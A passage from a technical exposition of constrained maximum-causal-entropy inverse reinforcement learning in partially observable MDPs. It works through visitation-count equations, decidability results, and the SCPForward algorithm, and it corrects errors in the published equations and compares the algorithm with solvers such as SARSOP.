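μ(s) = μ₀(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a) · ν(s′, a)

where μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum runs over all actions a and all states s′ outside T. A further equation connects the counts to the policy. Since the agent chooses actions only on the basis of observations,

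ν(s, a) = μ(s) · Σ O(z | s) · σ(a | z)

with the sum over all observations z.

Because the sum in the first equation leaves out transitions from target states, counting stops when a run first enters T. Each run therefore contributes either one visit to T or none. If 909 of 1,000 runs enter T, the average number of visits is 0.909, which is also the probability of success. Hence the probability of satisfying the formula is the sum of μ(s) over all target states, and the constraint on the policy is

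Σ μ(s) ≥ λ, with the sum over all s in T.

The run also has to end when the agent fails, although the published equation excludes only transitions from T. If the agent stayed in *failed* forever, the count for that state would be infinite, so the equations would have no finite solution.

Suppose that a policy reaches the exit with probability 0.2 at each step, hits an obstacle with probability 0.02, and otherwise continues. Let x be the expected number of visits to *running*. The run starts there and stays there with probability 0.78 at each step, so x = 1 + 0.78x and x = 1 ÷ 0.22, or about 4.55. The expected count for *succeeded* is 0.2x, or about 0.909, and the expected count for *failed* is 0.02x, or about 0.091. These two counts add up to 1 because every run eventually ends in one of the two states.

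The reward and the causal entropy use discounted counts, but these don't give the probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, a success after t steps contributes only 0.9ᵗ. Then x = 1 + 0.9 × 0.78x, so x is about 3.36, and the discounted count for *succeeded* is 0.9 × 0.2 × 3.36 = 0.604. If we tested this count against a threshold of 0.9, we would reject a policy that satisfies the constraint.

Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies. The table adds a more careful policy that reaches the exit with probability 0.05 per step and hits an obstacle with probability 0.001.

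| Policy | Probability of success | Discounted count, γ = 0.9 | Discounted count, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 0.909 | 0.604 | 0.905 |
| More careful | 0.980 | 0.308 | 0.962 |

The careful policy succeeds more often, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it looks much worse because it takes longer. With 0.999, the value in Djeumou and colleagues' 2021 experiments, the policies are ranked correctly and the error is small, though it is larger for the slower policy. Raising the discount factor is not a general solution. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, point out that solvers based on discounted rewards scale much worse when the factor is close to 1.

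Djeumou and colleagues keep two sets of counts for the same policy, a discounted set for the reward and the entropy and an undiscounted set for the formula. During learning, they soften the constraint with a slack variable and a penalty.

### When the agent cannot tell whether it has failed

Djeumou and colleagues allow a proposition to depend on either the state or the observation. If every proposition depends on the observation, the agent can track the automaton's state, so it always knows whether it has succeeded or failed and can use that state as part of its memory. In their 2021 maze example, the forbidden cells have their own observation, so the agent knows immediately when it enters one.

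If a proposition depends on the hidden state, as *camera* does in the corridor, the automaton's state is hidden too. Suppose the agent always goes EAST and sees "blank" after its first move. Either it slipped from cell 2 into the camera's cell, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or it stayed in cell 4, with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Given that it saw "blank", the probability that it has already failed is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.45), or 10 percent.

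Even when the agent reaches the goal, it may be unclear whether it has satisfied the specification. Suppose the second view is also blank and the third is "goal". The agent may have spent two steps in cell 4 and then slipped into the goal, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0405. It may also have slipped into the camera's cell and then walked through cell 2 to the goal, which has the same probability. So the probability that the agent has satisfied the specification is only 50 percent.

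The learner can still evaluate the policy in advance, because the counts cover all the product states, hidden or not. For always going EAST, they give the success probability of 0.95 found earlier. Hidden propositions do not make this calculation harder, but they restrict what the policy can do. If the task is to pass a beacon and then return, an agent that cannot detect the beacon has to decide when to turn back using only its belief. It may turn back too early or waste time by going too far.

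*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between reaching a target and knowing that one has reached it. The second objective, belief-reachability, requires that at some step the agent is in a target state and its belief assigns probability 1 to that state. The paper converts ordinary reachability into belief-reachability by making the target absorbing and adding a final action that reveals whether the agent is there. If the agent waits long enough before taking this action, its probability of reaching the target and confirming it can be made as close as desired to the best probability of reaching the target.

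A designer could avoid hidden propositions by writing the formula in terms of observations, but this can change what the formula requires. The corridor agent has no sensor for cameras, so if *camera* meant "the agent observes a camera", it would always be false. Any agent that reached the goal would then satisfy ¬*camera* U *goal*. A visible proposition doesn't give advance warning either. At the two doors, the agent sees the trap only after opening the door.

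### What an algorithm can decide

Once the policy is fixed, the product becomes a finite Markov chain, a process with no choices left, and the learner can find the counts by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. Determining whether any policy meets the threshold is much harder than evaluating a given one.

If a run has a fixed time limit, there are only finitely many possible histories, so an algorithm can in principle compare all deterministic policies. Without a limit, the best probability achievable within a given number of steps rises towards the overall maximum as that number grows, but no algorithm can tell in every case how much further it will rise, so the problem is undecidable. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) recall in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* that the problem remains undecidable even if an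 approximate answer is enough.

The problem becomes decidable when the designer demands success with probability 1, which is called almost-sure reachability. Junges, Jansen and Seshia study the version in which the agent must reach a goal with probability 1 and enter a bad state with probability 0. Because even a tiny probability of failure is too much, only the belief's support matters, meaning the set of states to which the belief assigns positive probability. A support counts as bad if any of its states is bad, and as a goal only if all its states are goals.

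In the corridor with the camera, an agent that knows it is in cell 4 can succeed almost surely by going WEST until it sees the goal. It could in theory slip back into the wall forever, but only with probability 0. An agent whose belief has support {cell 2, cell 4} cannot succeed almost surely, because either action in cell 2 may lead to the camera. This holds for any belief with that support, even one that gives cell 2 a probability of one in a million.

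Since a finite POMDP has finitely many supports, an algorithm can treat them as the states of an ordinary MDP and solve that. But the number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. The corridor's four cells have 15 non-empty subsets, while 30 states have more than a billion, although an algorithm can ignore subsets that mix states with different observations. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case every algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the model. A successful policy may also need exponential memory. Junges and colleagues developed a search that avoids listing the supports and can handle models with billions of them, but it may miss some supports from which success is possible.

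Another practical advantage of almost-sure problems is that their answer depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are, so errors in the estimated probabilities do not change it. Chatterjee and his co-authors add that a threshold below 1 can be difficult to choose when the model is imprecise. But in a noisy environment, satisfying the formula with probability 1 is often impossible, as in the corridor with the camera.

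In the two-door example, the agent can meet any threshold below 1 but never 1 itself, because every finite sequence of sounds is possible under both arrangements. This third case is called limit-sure success. An algorithm that considers only supports cannot detect it, since the support contains both arrangements until the agent opens a door. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can decide whether limit-sure success is possible, even when the task is only to reach a target.

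### POMDPs that regularly reveal their state

These problems become easier if the agent sometimes learns exactly where it is. Belly and colleagues call a POMDP strongly revealing if every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. Their example is a version of the two doors in which listening occasionally produces a sound that reveals for certain which side the tiger is on. If each listen has a 5 percent chance of producing such a sound, the agent can keep listening until it hears one, after 20 listens on average, and then open the correct door, which makes success almost sure rather than only limit-sure.

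Asadi and colleagues prove that this holds for all strongly revealing POMDPs. Whenever policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some policy succeeds with probability 1. They also show that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of success to any desired accuracy. The table summarises the results, where "exponential" means that some algorithm runs in time at most exponential in the size of the product.

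| Question | Reaching a target, any POMDP | Any LTL formula, any POMDP | Any LTL formula, strongly revealing product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a policy succeed with probability 1? | exponential | undecidable | exponential |
| Can policies come arbitrarily close to 1? | undecidable | undecidable | exponential |
| What is the highest probability, approximately? | undecidable | undecidable | exponential |

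A weaker condition defines weakly revealing POMDPs, in which the observations identify the current state infinitely often with probability 1, whatever the agent does. Belly and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide whether almost-sure success is possible in these POMDPs if the parity condition uses only the priorities 0, 1 and 2. These priorities can express requirements such as "visit A infinitely often" and "enter B only finitely often". With the priorities 1, 2 and 3, the problem is again undecidable.

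Hidden propositions limit the use of these results, because the agent has to learn the automaton's state as well as its position. The original corridor is weakly revealing if the run continues after the goal, since the agent keeps returning to cell 3 and recognises it. The product with the camera specification is not weakly revealing, because after the sequence "blank, blank, goal" the agent knows its cell but not whether the camera caught it on the way, and no later observation reveals this. The theory also presupposes a known discrete model and perfect revelations, as noted in *REBA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which builds a planner for continuous environments on the idea of revelation.

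Belly and colleagues also propose a test for POMDPs that are not revealing. The designer adds a small chance of a revealing signal to every transition, which can only help the agent. If almost-sure success is impossible in the modified model, it is also impossible in the original. A faster test reveals the state at every step, which gives the underlying MDP. They recommend trying this test first and using the slower one only if the underlying MDP has a solution. Passing both tests does not prove that the original POMDP has a solution. The two-door example passes both, although no policy succeeds almost surely in the original problem.

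### What limited memory gains and loses

Djeumou and colleagues avoid the undecidable question by fixing the number of memory states before they search for a policy. This makes the problem decidable, though still hard. The limit has to be a specific number because, according to Asadi and colleagues, the questions about limit-sure success and the highest probability remain undecidable if the controller may have any finite amount of memory.

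For almost-sure reachability, a memory limit also lowers the complexity. Chatterjee and his co-authors show that finding a memoryless policy is NP-complete, which means that a proposed policy is easy to check even though no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The check requires that, from every state the policy can reach, it might follow some path to the goal. This depends only on which actions the policy sometimes takes, not on their exact probabilities. In a corridor without a camera where moves never fail, always going EAST gets stuck in cell 4 and always going WEST gets stuck in cell 1, but any mixture of the two reaches the goal from every cell with probability 1.

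A learner limited to a fixed number of memory states may miss policies that need more. At the two doors, a controller that waits until one side leads by m sounds needs 2m − 1 memory states. A lead of three needs five states, and a lead of four, which succeeds with probability 0.999, needs seven. A designer who sets λ to 0.99 and allows only three memory states rules out the controller that waits for a lead of three.

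Randomness can partly replace memory. Suppose a controller with three memory states has counted one more sound from the left than from the right, and then hears another from the left. If it opens the door with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps listening without updating its count, it finds the treasure with probability 0.992. But it listens about 15 times on average, far more than the controller with five memory states. Lowering the probability of opening the door further raises the probability of finding the treasure only towards 0.995, so a controller of this kind cannot meet a threshold of 0.999 however long it listens.

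For some endless tasks, no finite amount of memory is enough. Belly and colleagues describe an agent that plays an infinite number of rounds and has to win infinitely many of them while losing only finitely many. In each round it can wait before committing, and after n uninformative signals in a row its risk of losing is 1 in 2ⁿ. An agent that waits for n such signals in round n expects to lose at most one round in total, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. But it has to count higher each round. An agent that can count only to 10 has a risk of at least 1 in 1,024 in every round, so it will almost surely lose infinitely often.

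A search with limited memory can show that a specification is achievable, because the learner can calculate the success probability of any controller it finds. If the search finds no suitable controller, the specification may be impossible to satisfy, it may require more memory, or the search may have missed a solution.

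## Learning a reward and a policy under the constraint

Evaluating a given controller is easy, but the learner also has to find a good one. Djeumou and colleagues start from a POMDP without a reward function, a set of demonstrations, and a formula φ with a threshold λ. They look for reward weights θ and a policy σ that meet three requirements:

1. The policy's expected features equal the expert's averages.
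2. The policy satisfies φ with probability at least λ.
3. No other policy that meets the first two requirements has greater causal entropy.

As before, σ is a memoryless policy on the product of the POMDP and the memory. The algorithm uses the weights θ to enforce the first requirement, rewarding features that the learner collects too rarely and penalising those it collects too often. The weights do not appear in any of the requirements themselves.

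### Why causal entropy

Many policies can match the expert's features. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most random of them, since any other choice would assume something the demonstrations do not support. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a practical reason. If the learner assumed that experts always act optimally, a single slip in a demonstration could rule out every sensible reward. With an entropy bonus, every action keeps some probability, so the learner can treat a slip as an unlikely choice.

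Plain entropy measures the randomness of the whole run, including events that the agent does not control. Suppose an agent chooses once between a path with only one possible end and a gamble that ends in one of nine places with equal probability. Plain entropy is greatest when all ten possible runs are equally likely, which requires the agent to gamble 90 percent of the time. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the agent's own choice and is greatest when the agent gambles half the time. Gleave and Toyer show that the plain entropy of a run is the sum of the causal entropy and the entropy of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls the entropy of the transitions "bonus entropy".

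*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out another defect of plain entropy. When transitions are random, the distribution over runs with the highest entropy may not correspond to any policy, because the agent's choices would have to depend on events that have not happened yet. Causal entropy avoids this by conditioning each action only on the past. Recent work still uses it, for instance *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026).

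Partial observability complicates this, because Djeumou and colleagues' measure conditions the action on the hidden state rather than the observation. Suppose the learner at the two doors hears one sound and always opens the door the sound indicates. It does not randomise, but given the true position of the treasure, it opens the right door with probability 0.85 and the wrong one with probability 0.15, so its causal entropy at this step is 0.42 (with natural logarithms). Noisy sensors thus bring back some of the bonus that causal entropy was meant to remove. Random memory updates can similarly add entropy if each action also selects the next memory state, as in Junges and colleagues' construction.

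### The problem in visitation counts

Both the entropy and the expected features are sums over infinitely many time steps. Djeumou and colleagues turn them into finite sums with the discounted visitation counts μ(s) and ν(s, a), in which a visit after t steps has weight γᵗ. The ratio ν(s, a) ÷ μ(s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the causal entropy is

H = −Σ ν(s, a) · log(ν(s, a) ÷ μ(s))

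with the sum over all states and actions. For example, a state with a count of 4 and two equally likely actions has ν = 2 for each action and contributes 4 × 0.693 = 2.77. The expected return is simpler still, Σ R(s, a) · ν(s, a), which is linear in the counts.

These counts satisfy the same kind of equation as the undiscounted ones, with a factor γ and no stop at the target states:

μ(s) = μ₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a) · ν(s′, a)

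with the sum over all previous states s′ and actions a. This is the flow constraint. In addition, the counts ν(s, a) must be non-negative and add up to μ(s) for each state.

In a fully visible MDP, the counts need no other constraints. The constraints are all linear, and Djeumou and colleagues prove that the entropy is concave in the counts, meaning that the average of two sets of counts has an entropy at least as high as the average of their entropies. The problem is therefore convex, so any local optimum is global. Gleave and Toyer describe soft value iteration, a standard method for a given reward. It works backwards from the last step and computes a value Q for each action, equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value of a state is V = log Σ exp(Q), and the agent takes each action with probability exp(Q − V).

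Soft value iteration chooses action probabilities separately for every state, which a learner with partial observations cannot do. Its counts must also satisfy the observation constraint:

ν(s, a) = μ(s) · Σ O(z | s) · σ(a | z), with the sum over all observations z.

This constraint makes the problem nonconvex because it multiplies two unknowns, the count μ(s) and the policy σ(a | z). Suppose an agent passes through two rooms that look alike. In the first room, turning left leads to the second room and turning right ends the run. In the second, turning right leads to the exit and turning left leads to a dead end. An agent that always turns left does so once in each room, while an agent that always turns right never reaches the second. If we ignore discounting, the two agents' counts average to half a left turn in the first room, half a visit to the second, and half a left turn there. To produce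 these counts, an agent would have to turn left half the time in the first room and every time in the second. A memoryless agent cannot do that because it cannot tell the rooms apart, so the average of two valid solutions is invalid.

If this agent turns left with probability p, it reaches the exit with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. With two memory states, it could succeed every time. But memory does not make the problem convex, because states with the same observation and memory state still share action probabilities.

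### The outer loop: adjusting the reward

The information gap can make an exact match with the expert's features impossible, and so can a small number of demonstrations. Djeumou and colleagues therefore move the matching requirement into the objective. If F(σ) stands for the policy's expected features and F_E for the expert's averages, the problem becomes

minimise over θ: the maximum over σ of H(σ) + θ · (F(σ) − F_E).

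A solution is a saddle point, where σ is the best policy for the weights θ and no change in θ lowers the objective. Since θ · F(σ) is the policy's expected return under the reward weights θ, the inner maximisation is the forward problem with an entropy bonus.

The outer loop starts with a uniformly random policy. In each iteration it solves the forward problem for the current weights and then takes a gradient step:

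new θ = old θ − η · (F(σ) − F_E)

where η is the step size. If the learner drives on gravel more than the expert did, the weight for gravel goes down.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between left and right, the only feature counts left turns, and the expert turned left in 80 percent of the demonstrations. For weight θ, the best policy turns left with probability e^θ ÷ (1 + e^θ). The loop starts at θ = 0, where the probability is 0.5, which is 0.3 below the expert's rate. With η = 2, the weight rises to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65. The next two steps raise the probability to 0.71 and 0.75, and the weight converges to log 4, or about 1.39, where the probability is 0.8.

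If the expert had always turned left, the weight would grow forever, since no finite weight gives a probability of 1. The same happens when the information gap prevents the learner from matching the expert's features. For example, if the recordings from the two doors include the outcomes, no policy available to the learner matches the expert's average of zero traps, so the gradient never reaches zero and the penalty for the trap keeps growing. The saddle-point formulation makes every forward problem solvable, but it does not guarantee that the weights converge. The published listing of the outer loop has no stopping rule, so in such cases the step size and the number of iterations determine how large the weights become. As they grow, the entropy matters less and the learner randomises less.

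Gleave and Toyer prove that, for a fully observable MDP and a linear reward, this gradient step is the same as a step that raises the likelihood of the demonstrations under a model of a nearly optimal expert. The likelihood interpretation also applies to non-linear rewards such as neural networks, which the 2023 version of Djeumou and colleagues' algorithm allows. Gleave and Toyer note that feature matching no longer justifies such rewards, although they seem to work well in practice.

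### The inner loop: one step of SCPForward

Djeumou and colleagues solve the forward problem with SCPForward, named after sequential convex programming, which replaces a nonconvex problem with a series of easier ones. The algorithm starts with a policy σ̂ whose exact counts μ̂ and ν̂ are known. It then simplifies the problem near this policy, solves the simplified problem, and checks whether the result is an improvement.

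The first simplification replaces the product of a count and a probability with a linear expression:

μ · σ ≈ μ̂ · σ + (μ − μ̂) · σ̂

Suppose the current count is 4 and the probability is 0.5. For a count of 5 and a probability of 0.6, the true product is 3.0, and the linear expression gives 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.9. The error is the product of the two changes, 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Halving both changes would reduce the error to a quarter, which is why the method is accurate for small steps.

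SCPForward also replaces the entropy with a linear expression. Most of its terms cancel, leaving a bonus of −log π̂(a | s) each time the agent takes action a in state s, where π̂(a | s) is that action's current probability. The bonus encourages rare actions, since an action that the agent now takes 10 percent of the time earns 2.3, while one that it takes 90 percent of the time earns 0.1.

The linearised constraints can contradict the others. In the example above, a new count of 1 and a probability of 0.1 would give 4 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.5 = −1.1, but ν cannot be negative. SCPForward adds a slack variable k(s, a) to each linearised constraint, which allows the constraint to be violated with a penalty of β per unit. The 2021 experiments use β = 1,000. The published objective subtracts β times the sum of the slack variables, which cannot be right because that sum is always zero. For each state, the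 linear expressions for all actions add up to μ(s), and so do the counts ν(s, a). The penalty has to apply to the absolute values of the slack variables.

A trust region keeps the new policy close to the old one. Each new action probability must lie between σ̂ ÷ ρ and σ̂ · ρ, where σ̂ is the old probability and ρ is greater than 1. An action with probability 0 would keep that probability forever, which is one reason to start from the uniform policy. SCPForward multiplies ρ by 1.5 after a success and divides it by 1.5 after a failure. But with the published starting value of 1.01, a single failure would reduce ρ to 0.67, making the lower limit exceed the upper one. The published stopping value of 0.0001 suggests that the rule should apply to ρ − 1, which starts at 0.01.

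The simplified problem is a linear program, which the commercial solver Gurobi solves. SCPForward keeps only the policy from this solution and recomputes the policy's exact counts and objective from the model. If the exact objective is at least as high as before, SCPForward accepts the policy and expands the trust region. Otherwise it returns to the old policy and contracts the region. It stops when the region is very small. Djeumou and colleagues call the recomputation the verification step and present it as their addition to earlier methods, which accumulate errors because they continue from the inexact counts.

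The table shows four steps of the example with the two look-alike rooms, starting at p = 0.25. For simplicity, the agent maximises only its probability of reaching the exit, without entropy or discounting, and the trust region starts at ρ = 1.6.

| Current p | ρ | Proposed p | Linear estimate of success | True success | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.263 | 0.240 | accept |
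| 0.40 | 1.9 | 0.684 | 0.297 | 0.216 | reject |
| 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.625 | 0.285 | 0.234 | reject |
| 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.272 | 0.246 | accept |

The linear program's solution is always on the edge of the trust region, because a linear objective has no peak inside it. Its estimates are always too high, and three of them exceed 0.27, although no memoryless policy can do better than 0.25. The recomputation keeps SCPForward from accepting the second proposal, which would make the agent worse, and further steps bring p close to 0.5.

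### The correct equation for the exact counts

The published equation for the recomputation contains a mistake. To derive the correct one, we substitute the observation constraint into the flow constraint. The number of times the agent takes action a in a previous state s′ is μ(s′) · Σ O(z | s′) · σ(a | z), so

μ(s) = μ₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a) · μ(s′) · Σ O(z | s′) · σ(a | z)

The first sum runs over previous states and actions, and the second over observations. Both versions of the paper print O(z | s) instead of O(z | s′), which makes the agent's action depend on what it observes after moving. For example, an agent in the four-cell corridor might go EAST when it sees "blank" and WEST when it sees "goal". From cell 2, it reaches the goal in cell 3 with probability 0.9. The printed equation gives 0.1 because it uses the observation in cell 3, and so the action WEST.

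The 2021 version also omits the discount factor. Adding up the correct equation over all states gives total = 1 + γ · total, so the counts add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), or 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Without γ, this becomes total = 1 + total, which has no solution if runs never end. If they do end, the equation gives undiscounted counts, but the entropy and the reward need discounted ones. Both versions also mistakenly define the counts as sums from step 1, while the flow constraint correctly includes step 0. These errors may be only in the text, since the published results do not look like those of a program that contained them.

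### The formula as a soft constraint

The specification adds the undiscounted counts that give the probability of satisfying the formula, called μˢᵖ and νˢᵖ. They have their own flow and observation constraints, which almost doubles the number of variables. The linear program requires

Σ μˢᵖ(s) + Γ ≥ λ, with the sum over all target states s,

where Γ ≥ 0 is the shortfall. The objective loses βˢᵖ · Γ, and in 2021 Djeumou and colleagues set βˢᵖ to 10. The verification step recomputes the probability and applies the same penalty to any true shortfall, but gives no credit for exceeding λ.

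The constraint is therefore soft, and a policy that misses the threshold by 0.1 loses one unit of the objective. Whether this penalty is enough depends on how much reward the learner gives up by complying. Suppose the learned reward in the two-door example is −1 for each listen and 0 otherwise, and λ = 0.9. If we ignore entropy and discounting, a learner that listens once and then opens the indicated door succeeds with probability 0.85, so its objective is −1 − 10 × 0.05 = −1.5. The best policy that meets the threshold listens 1.7 times on average and scores −1.7. The learner therefore listens once and violates the specification. Raising the probability above 0.85 takes about 14 listens per unit of probability, so the learner would comply only if the penalty were above 14.

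The entropy term can also outweigh the penalty. A single uniformly random choice among four actions adds log 4, or 1.39, to an undiscounted entropy, which is more than the penalty for missing the threshold by 0.1. The penalty also stays fixed, while the reward weights may grow from one outer iteration to the next.

SCPForward can return a policy that fails to satisfy the specification, although Djeumou and colleagues write that the verification step ensures that the policy satisfies it. The algorithm compares only total objectives, so it may accept a policy whose probability of success falls from 0.9 to 0.8 if reward and entropy together rise by more than 1. It also returns a policy when no policy can meet the threshold, as with λ = 0.97 in the corridor with the camera. The designer should therefore check the returned policy's probability of success, which the verification step has already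 computed. If it is too low, a higher penalty may help, or the threshold may be impossible to meet.

The formula also affects the learned reward. If the constraint alone makes the learner avoid gravel as much as the expert did, the gradient for gravel's weight is zero, so the weight does not change. The learned reward may then lack a penalty for gravel, and a designer who reuses the reward for another robot should supply the formula again.

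### Local optimality

The abstract of the 2023 version claims convergence to a locally optimal policy. The claim in the text is weaker and is based on general results about sequential convex programming. The policies approach points where no small change improves the objective to first order, but may oscillate between several of them. Convergence to a single local optimum requires further assumptions about the objective.

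A local optimum can be much worse than the best policy. Suppose the agent passes through three rooms that look alike. Turning left in all three earns 1, turning right in the first ends the run with a reward of 0.8, and turning right later earns nothing. An agent that turns left with probability p earns 0.8(1 − p) + p³ on average. At p = 0.5, a small increase in p lowers this value, because p³ rises at a rate of 0.75 while 0.8(1 − p) falls at a rate of 0.8. Without an entropy bonus, small steps from the uniform policy therefore lead to always turning right, which earns 0.8, although always turning left would earn 1.

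These results cover only the inner loop. The outer loop's gradient step is correct if σ is the best policy for the current weights, but SCPForward may return a worse one. Each call also starts from the policy the previous call returned, which saves time but can keep the learner near the same local optimum.

### Comparison with other solvers

Djeumou and colleagues also compared SCPForward with existing POMDP solvers on the forward problem, using the true reward and no formula. The main comparison was with SARSOP, a solver from 2008 that plans over beliefs. Each solver had an hour per problem on a desktop computer. In the table, "memory" is the number of memory states in SCPForward's policy, and the number of states includes these memory states.

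| Problem | Memory | States | SCPForward: reward | SCPForward: seconds | SARSOP: reward | SARSOP: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | 17 | 39.24 | 0.1 | 47.83 | 0.24 |
| Maze | 10 | 161 | 46.32 | 2.04 | as above | as above |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 1 | 102 | 19.71 | 8.79 | 19.80 | 0.02 |
| Rock | 1 | 550 | 19.68 | 12.2 | 19.83 | 0.05 |
| Rock | 5 | 2,746 | 19.82 | 97.84 | as above | as above |
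| Intercept | 1 | 1,321 | 19.83 | 10.28 | 19.83 | 13.71 |
| Intercept, slippery | 1 | 1,321 | 19.81 | 13.18 | 19.81 | 81.19 |
| Avoid | 1 | 2,241 | 9.86 | 34.74 | 9.86 | 9.19 |
| Avoid, slippery | 1 | 2,241 | 9.86 | 14.63 | 9.86 | 210.47 |
| Evade, slippery | 1 | 2,081 | 96.79 | 26.25 | 95.28 | 3,600 |
| Avoid, larger | 1 | 19,797 | 9.72 | 3,503 | none | time-out |
| Evade, larger | 1 | 36,361 | 94.97 | 3,600 | none | time-out |

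SARSOP is the better choice on the small problems. It solves Rock more than 200 times as fast as memoryless SCPForward and earns slightly more reward. On Maze, SCPForward without memory is faster than SARSOP but earns 18 percent less, and with ten memory states it is slower and still earns less. The advantage shifts toward SCPForward when the models are larger or the agent may slip. Slipping increases the solution time on Intercept almost sixfold for SARSOP, but by 28 percent for SCPForward. On the two largest models, SARSOP found no policy within the one-hour limit, while SCPForward found one for each, although it used the full hour on Evade. Of the other two solvers, SolvePOMDP solved only Maze and PRISM-POMDP produced no usable results.

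In the 2021 supplement's table, SARSOP was at most about 14 times slower than SCPForward where it finished, and almost four times faster on Avoid without slipping. These results do not support the supplement's claim that SARSOP is at least a hundred times slower whenever it succeeds on large problems. The comparison is also uneven, because SARSOP searches for a policy that is provably close to optimal, while SCPForward has no such bound.

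The advantage on large models comes entirely from memoryless policies. Djeumou and colleagues report that memoryless policies are optimal or nearly optimal in Intercept and Evade, and the results on the smaller Avoid model agree, since both solvers earn 9.86. The results therefore do not show that SCPForward can handle a large model where the learner needs memory. If each call in the outer loop took an hour, as on the largest Evade model, 100 iterations would take about four days.

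These measurements date from 2021. Djeumou and colleagues published them in the June 2022 conference version and repeated them in the 2023 version. SARSOP is still usually considered the best solver of its kind for small and moderate problems, according to *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025), but newer methods outperform it on large ones. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues train a neural network with memory by simulating the POMDP. They then extract a small finite-state controller that imitates the network and compute the controller's exact value from the model.

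Their method, Lexpop, took about half an hour per problem on a laptop processor. Its controllers reached the goal with probability 0.84 to 0.85 on a version of Evade with 314,000 states, almost nine times as many as in Djeumou and colleagues' largest model. SAYNT, a leading solver that combines beliefs with a search over controllers, achieved 0.58 in the same time. On a version of Intercept with 130,000 states, Lexpop achieved 0.98 to 0.99 and SAYNT achieved 0.80. Lexpop's extracted controllers had only three to six memory states. SAYNT did better on a rock-sampling problem with 11,000 states.

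Hudák and colleagues did not test SCPForward, and their instances and objectives differ from the earlier ones, so the figures do not give a direct ranking. Lexpop maximises either a reward or the probability of reaching a target, so to replace SCPForward in the inner loop, it would have to combine the learned reward with causal entropy and a threshold on the formula.

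## Does a specification close the gap? The maze experiments

Djeumou and colleagues tested their algorithm on small simulated worlds adapted from a benchmark collection by Junges, Jansen and Seshia. They describe one in detail, a maze in which the agent has to reach a target quickly and avoid two bad cells. The maze is small enough that we can work out by hand what an agent with a partial view can do.

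### The maze

The maze has a top row of five cells and three corridors leading south from it.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | 7 | | 8 |
| 9 | | 10 | | 11 |
| 12 (bad) | | 13 (target) | | 14 (bad) |

According to Djeumou and colleagues, the agent perceives only the walls next to its cell. It recognises cell 1 by the walls to the west and north, but cells 2 and 4 look alike. So do all six cells from 6 to 11, which have walls to the east and west. The target has its own observation, and the two bad cells share another. The agent slips with probability 0.1. A run ends in cell 13 or cell 14, while an agent that enters cell 12 can leave it again. (The results table lists 17 states and 11 observations instead of the 14 and 7 in this description, so the program seems to have used a slightly larger model.)

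The reward has three features: −1 for every step, 1 for reaching the target and −1 for being in a bad cell. The specification is G ¬*bad*, "never in a bad cell", and the satisfaction threshold is 0.9.

The identical corridor cells are the main difficulty. The agent should go north in the left and right corridors and south in the middle one, but a memoryless agent must treat all six cells the same. Suppose it never slips and goes north with probability 0.5 whenever it sees walls to the east and west. From cell 9, it gets back to the top row with probability 1/3 and otherwise ends up in bad cell 12. When it enters the middle corridor from cell 3, it reaches the target before returning to cell 3, also with probability 1/3. If it goes north with probability 0.9 instead, it escapes from cell 9 with probability 0.89, but its probability of getting down the middle corridor on each attempt falls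 to 1/91.

An agent with three memory states can avoid this trade-off. It goes north in every corridor until it reaches the top row. In a corner it turns towards the centre and remembers the direction to take in cells 2 and 4. In cell 3 it turns south and remembers that it is in the middle corridor. Apart from slips and a possible wrong turn at the start, it takes extra steps only when it begins in the middle corridor, because it first walks up to cell 3 and then back down.

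### Two experts and eight learners

Djeumou and colleagues collected ten demonstrations from each of two experts. The first saw the whole state and followed an optimal policy for the underlying MDP. The second saw only what the learner saw and followed a locally optimal controller with 15 memory states. The learner always had the partial view, so there was an information gap only when it learned from the first expert. For each expert, the researchers trained learners with and without the formula and with one or ten memory states, giving eight combinations. They scored the learned policies with the true reward function, which the learners did not know.

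The next table gives the experts' scores and those of two solvers that knew the true reward. The solvers' scores show how well a learner could do if it inferred the reward perfectly.

| Policy | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with full view | none needed | 48.22 |
| Expert with partial view | 15 states | 47.83 |
| SARSOP, true reward | belief | 47.83 |
| SCPForward, true reward | 10 states | 46.32 |
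| SCPForward, true reward | 3 states | 44.98 |
| SCPForward, true reward | 1 state | 39.24 |

A policy with three memory states recovers two thirds of the difference between the memoryless policy and SARSOP, and one with ten recovers 82 percent. The second expert has more memory than any learner, so it can do things the learners cannot imitate even when there is no information gap.

### What the formula changed

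Djeumou and colleagues report how much worse each kind of learner did when its demonstrations came from the expert with the full view instead of the one with the partial view.

| Learner | Loss without the formula | Loss with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| One memory state | 57% | almost none |
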